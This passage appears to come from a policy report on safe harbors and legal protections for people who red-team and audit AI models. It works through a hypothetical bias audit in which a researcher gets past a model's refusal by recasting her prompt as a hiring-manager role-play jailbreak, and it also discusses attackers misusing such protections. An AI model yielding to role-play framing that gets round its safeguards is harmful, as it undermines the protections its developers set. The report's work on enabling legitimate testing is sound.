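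|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal safe harbor | No | Yes | Mostly | Partly | No |
| Technical safe harbor | Mostly | No | Partly | No | No |
| Contract as a hired auditor | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | Partly | No |
| Exemption from section 1201 | No | No | No | Mostly | No |
| Research defense to the CFAA | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Statute barring retaliation by developers | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
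| Defense for testing illegal content | No | No | No | No | Yes |

A company can suspend an account without any legal claim, so remedies that only remove legal claims do not prevent suspension. These include the legal safe harbor, the section 1201 exemption and the two research defenses. The technical safe harbor helps, but the company promises only reasonable efforts and makes the first decision. A hired auditor usually keeps its access until the contract ends. A statute could go further and let a court order the company to restore an account.

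Three of the remedies address contract suits. The legal safe harbor waives the terms that forbid the research, an auditor's contract permits the work it describes, and a statute against retaliation would bar the suit. The technical safe harbor does not prevent a suit, because a company could leave a researcher's account open and still sue, although it would have little reason to. The section 1201 exemption and the research defenses apply to public law, so the contract still binds the researcher.

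**The CFAA.** A legal safe harbor and an auditor's contract both authorize access, which removes most of the risk, but they cannot authorize a tester to read data that belongs to the company's customers. A technical safe harbor helps indirectly, because a tester whose account stays open has no ban to evade, though she could still face a claim that she damaged the system. A research defense would apply against both companies and prosecutors. The statute against retaliation would bind only the developer, and the section 1201 exemption explicitly provides no defense to liability under the CFAA. A defense for creating illegal images would not excuse breaking into a computer either.

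**Section 1201.** Through a legal safe harbor or an auditor's contract, a developer can permit people to bypass locks on its own works, but not on works that someone else owns, such as a component it has licensed. A statute against retaliation has the same gap, because the other owner could still sue. An exemption covers every owner's claims, but it lasts three years and does not cover the distribution of tools. The technical safe harbor and the other two defenses do not remove this barrier, because the first concerns accounts and the others concern different offenses.

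**Illegal content.** Only a defense written for this purpose works, since the other six remedies remove claims by companies or liability under other statutes.

No remedy in the table removes every barrier. For research that involves no illegal content and no works owned by third parties, the two safe harbors together remove most of the barriers. A company could adopt both without waiting for Congress.

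### The remedies applied to one bias audit

Suppose the sociologist with the invented résumés prepares 5,000 of them, half with names common among white Americans and half with names common among Black Americans. She sends them to a hosted model through its API and asks which applicants to interview. This part of the audit probably breaks no rule, so she needs no remedy for it.

The model then starts replying that it cannot judge applicants. She rewords her prompt as a role-play in which the model is a hiring manager, and it complies. The company's software flags this as a jailbreak and closes her account after 2,000 résumés.

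The suspension can change the result of her study. If the model recommends 50% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 47% of those with Black-sounding names, the gap is 3 points. With 2,500 résumés in each group, the margin of error on that gap is about 2.8 points, so she can report evidence of bias. With 1,000 in each group, the margin is about 4.4 points, and the gap could easily be chance.

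An exemption from section 1201 would not help her finish. The Register of Copyrights considered it unlikely that a role-play prompt violates that law, and an exemption would not reopen her account. A research defense to the CFAA would matter only if she evaded the ban, and the company could still close her new account. Anthropic's current promise would not cover her, because she was looking for bias in the model's answers, not a flaw in its infrastructure.

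A legal safe harbor like HackerOne's would let her publish the first 2,000 results without fearing a lawsuit from the company, which matters because the paper would document her jailbreak. She still could not collect the other 3,000 results.

Of the developers' promises, only the technical safe harbor would let her complete the audit. If she had registered beforehand, the company could match the flagged prompts to her plan and restore her access. But if the company updated the model while she waited 30 days for an appeal, she would have to start again to be sure that all 5,000 answers came from the same version.

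### Could attackers use the protection?

Longpre and colleagues argue that a safe harbor would not help attackers, because it would protect only people who can later show that they followed the rules. Someone who used a jailbreak to commit fraud could not show this, so the company could still sue them or call the police.

This answer works well for the legal safe harbor. An attacker using a false name does not worry much about being sued for breach of contract, and developers rarely bring such suits. A company therefore loses little by giving up the right to sue honest testers.

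This argument is less convincing for the technical safe harbor, because attackers also want what it gives the user, an account that stays open while it produces forbidden content. By the time the company finds out that a registered researcher was lying, she may already have the instructions for a weapon. An attacker could also steal a real researcher's login.

Companies can reduce this risk by setting stricter conditions for protecting more dangerous research. Someone posing as a researcher can do little harm with a model's racist jokes, so a company could keep accounts open for that work after a simple registration. It could require advance approval and closer monitoring for tests involving biological weapons or working malware. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that others may weigh the risks differently and that the question needs more empirical study.

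### Who chooses the testers, and who pays for the checks?

A company that approves each researcher can turn away its critics. Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to get into OpenAI's programs, and that some applicants never heard back. Letting universities approve researchers instead would reduce this problem, but a company could still choose which universities to work with.

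Their registration scheme might also exclude Southen and Boucher, whose suspensions are two of the best documented, because the company would check whether an account belongs to someone at a recognized academic or research institution. A nonprofit could solve this by sponsoring independent testers, if it were willing to answer for their conduct.

Verifying researchers need not take much staff time. If 3,000 people a year applied and each application took two hours to check, the company would need about three full-time employees to do the 6,000 hours of work. Registration might also save some work, because staff could quickly find the few flagged accounts that belonged to researchers. A small developer would find it harder to spare the staff, which is an argument for having universities or a shared body check applications.

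### Is protection enough without access?

Legal protection alone does not give a researcher the access she needs to test a model. Portugal's law, for example, protects her from prosecution but does not provide an account, API credits or a guarantee that the model will stay the same during her study. If the model is hosted, the company still controls all three.

A right of access would be expensive for companies, which would have to supply computing power to people they had not chosen and might have to keep old versions of a model running. Longpre and colleagues make a narrower request, that companies stop penalizing researchers who already have access. They regard earlier, deeper or subsidized access as a separate improvement.

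That narrower demand is easier to justify. A researcher who pays for her API requests like any other customer asks only that the company not cut her off for research that meets published conditions. The EU code goes further by requiring free access, but only for evaluators the developer accepts, so the strongest guarantees go to testers who already have the developer's approval.
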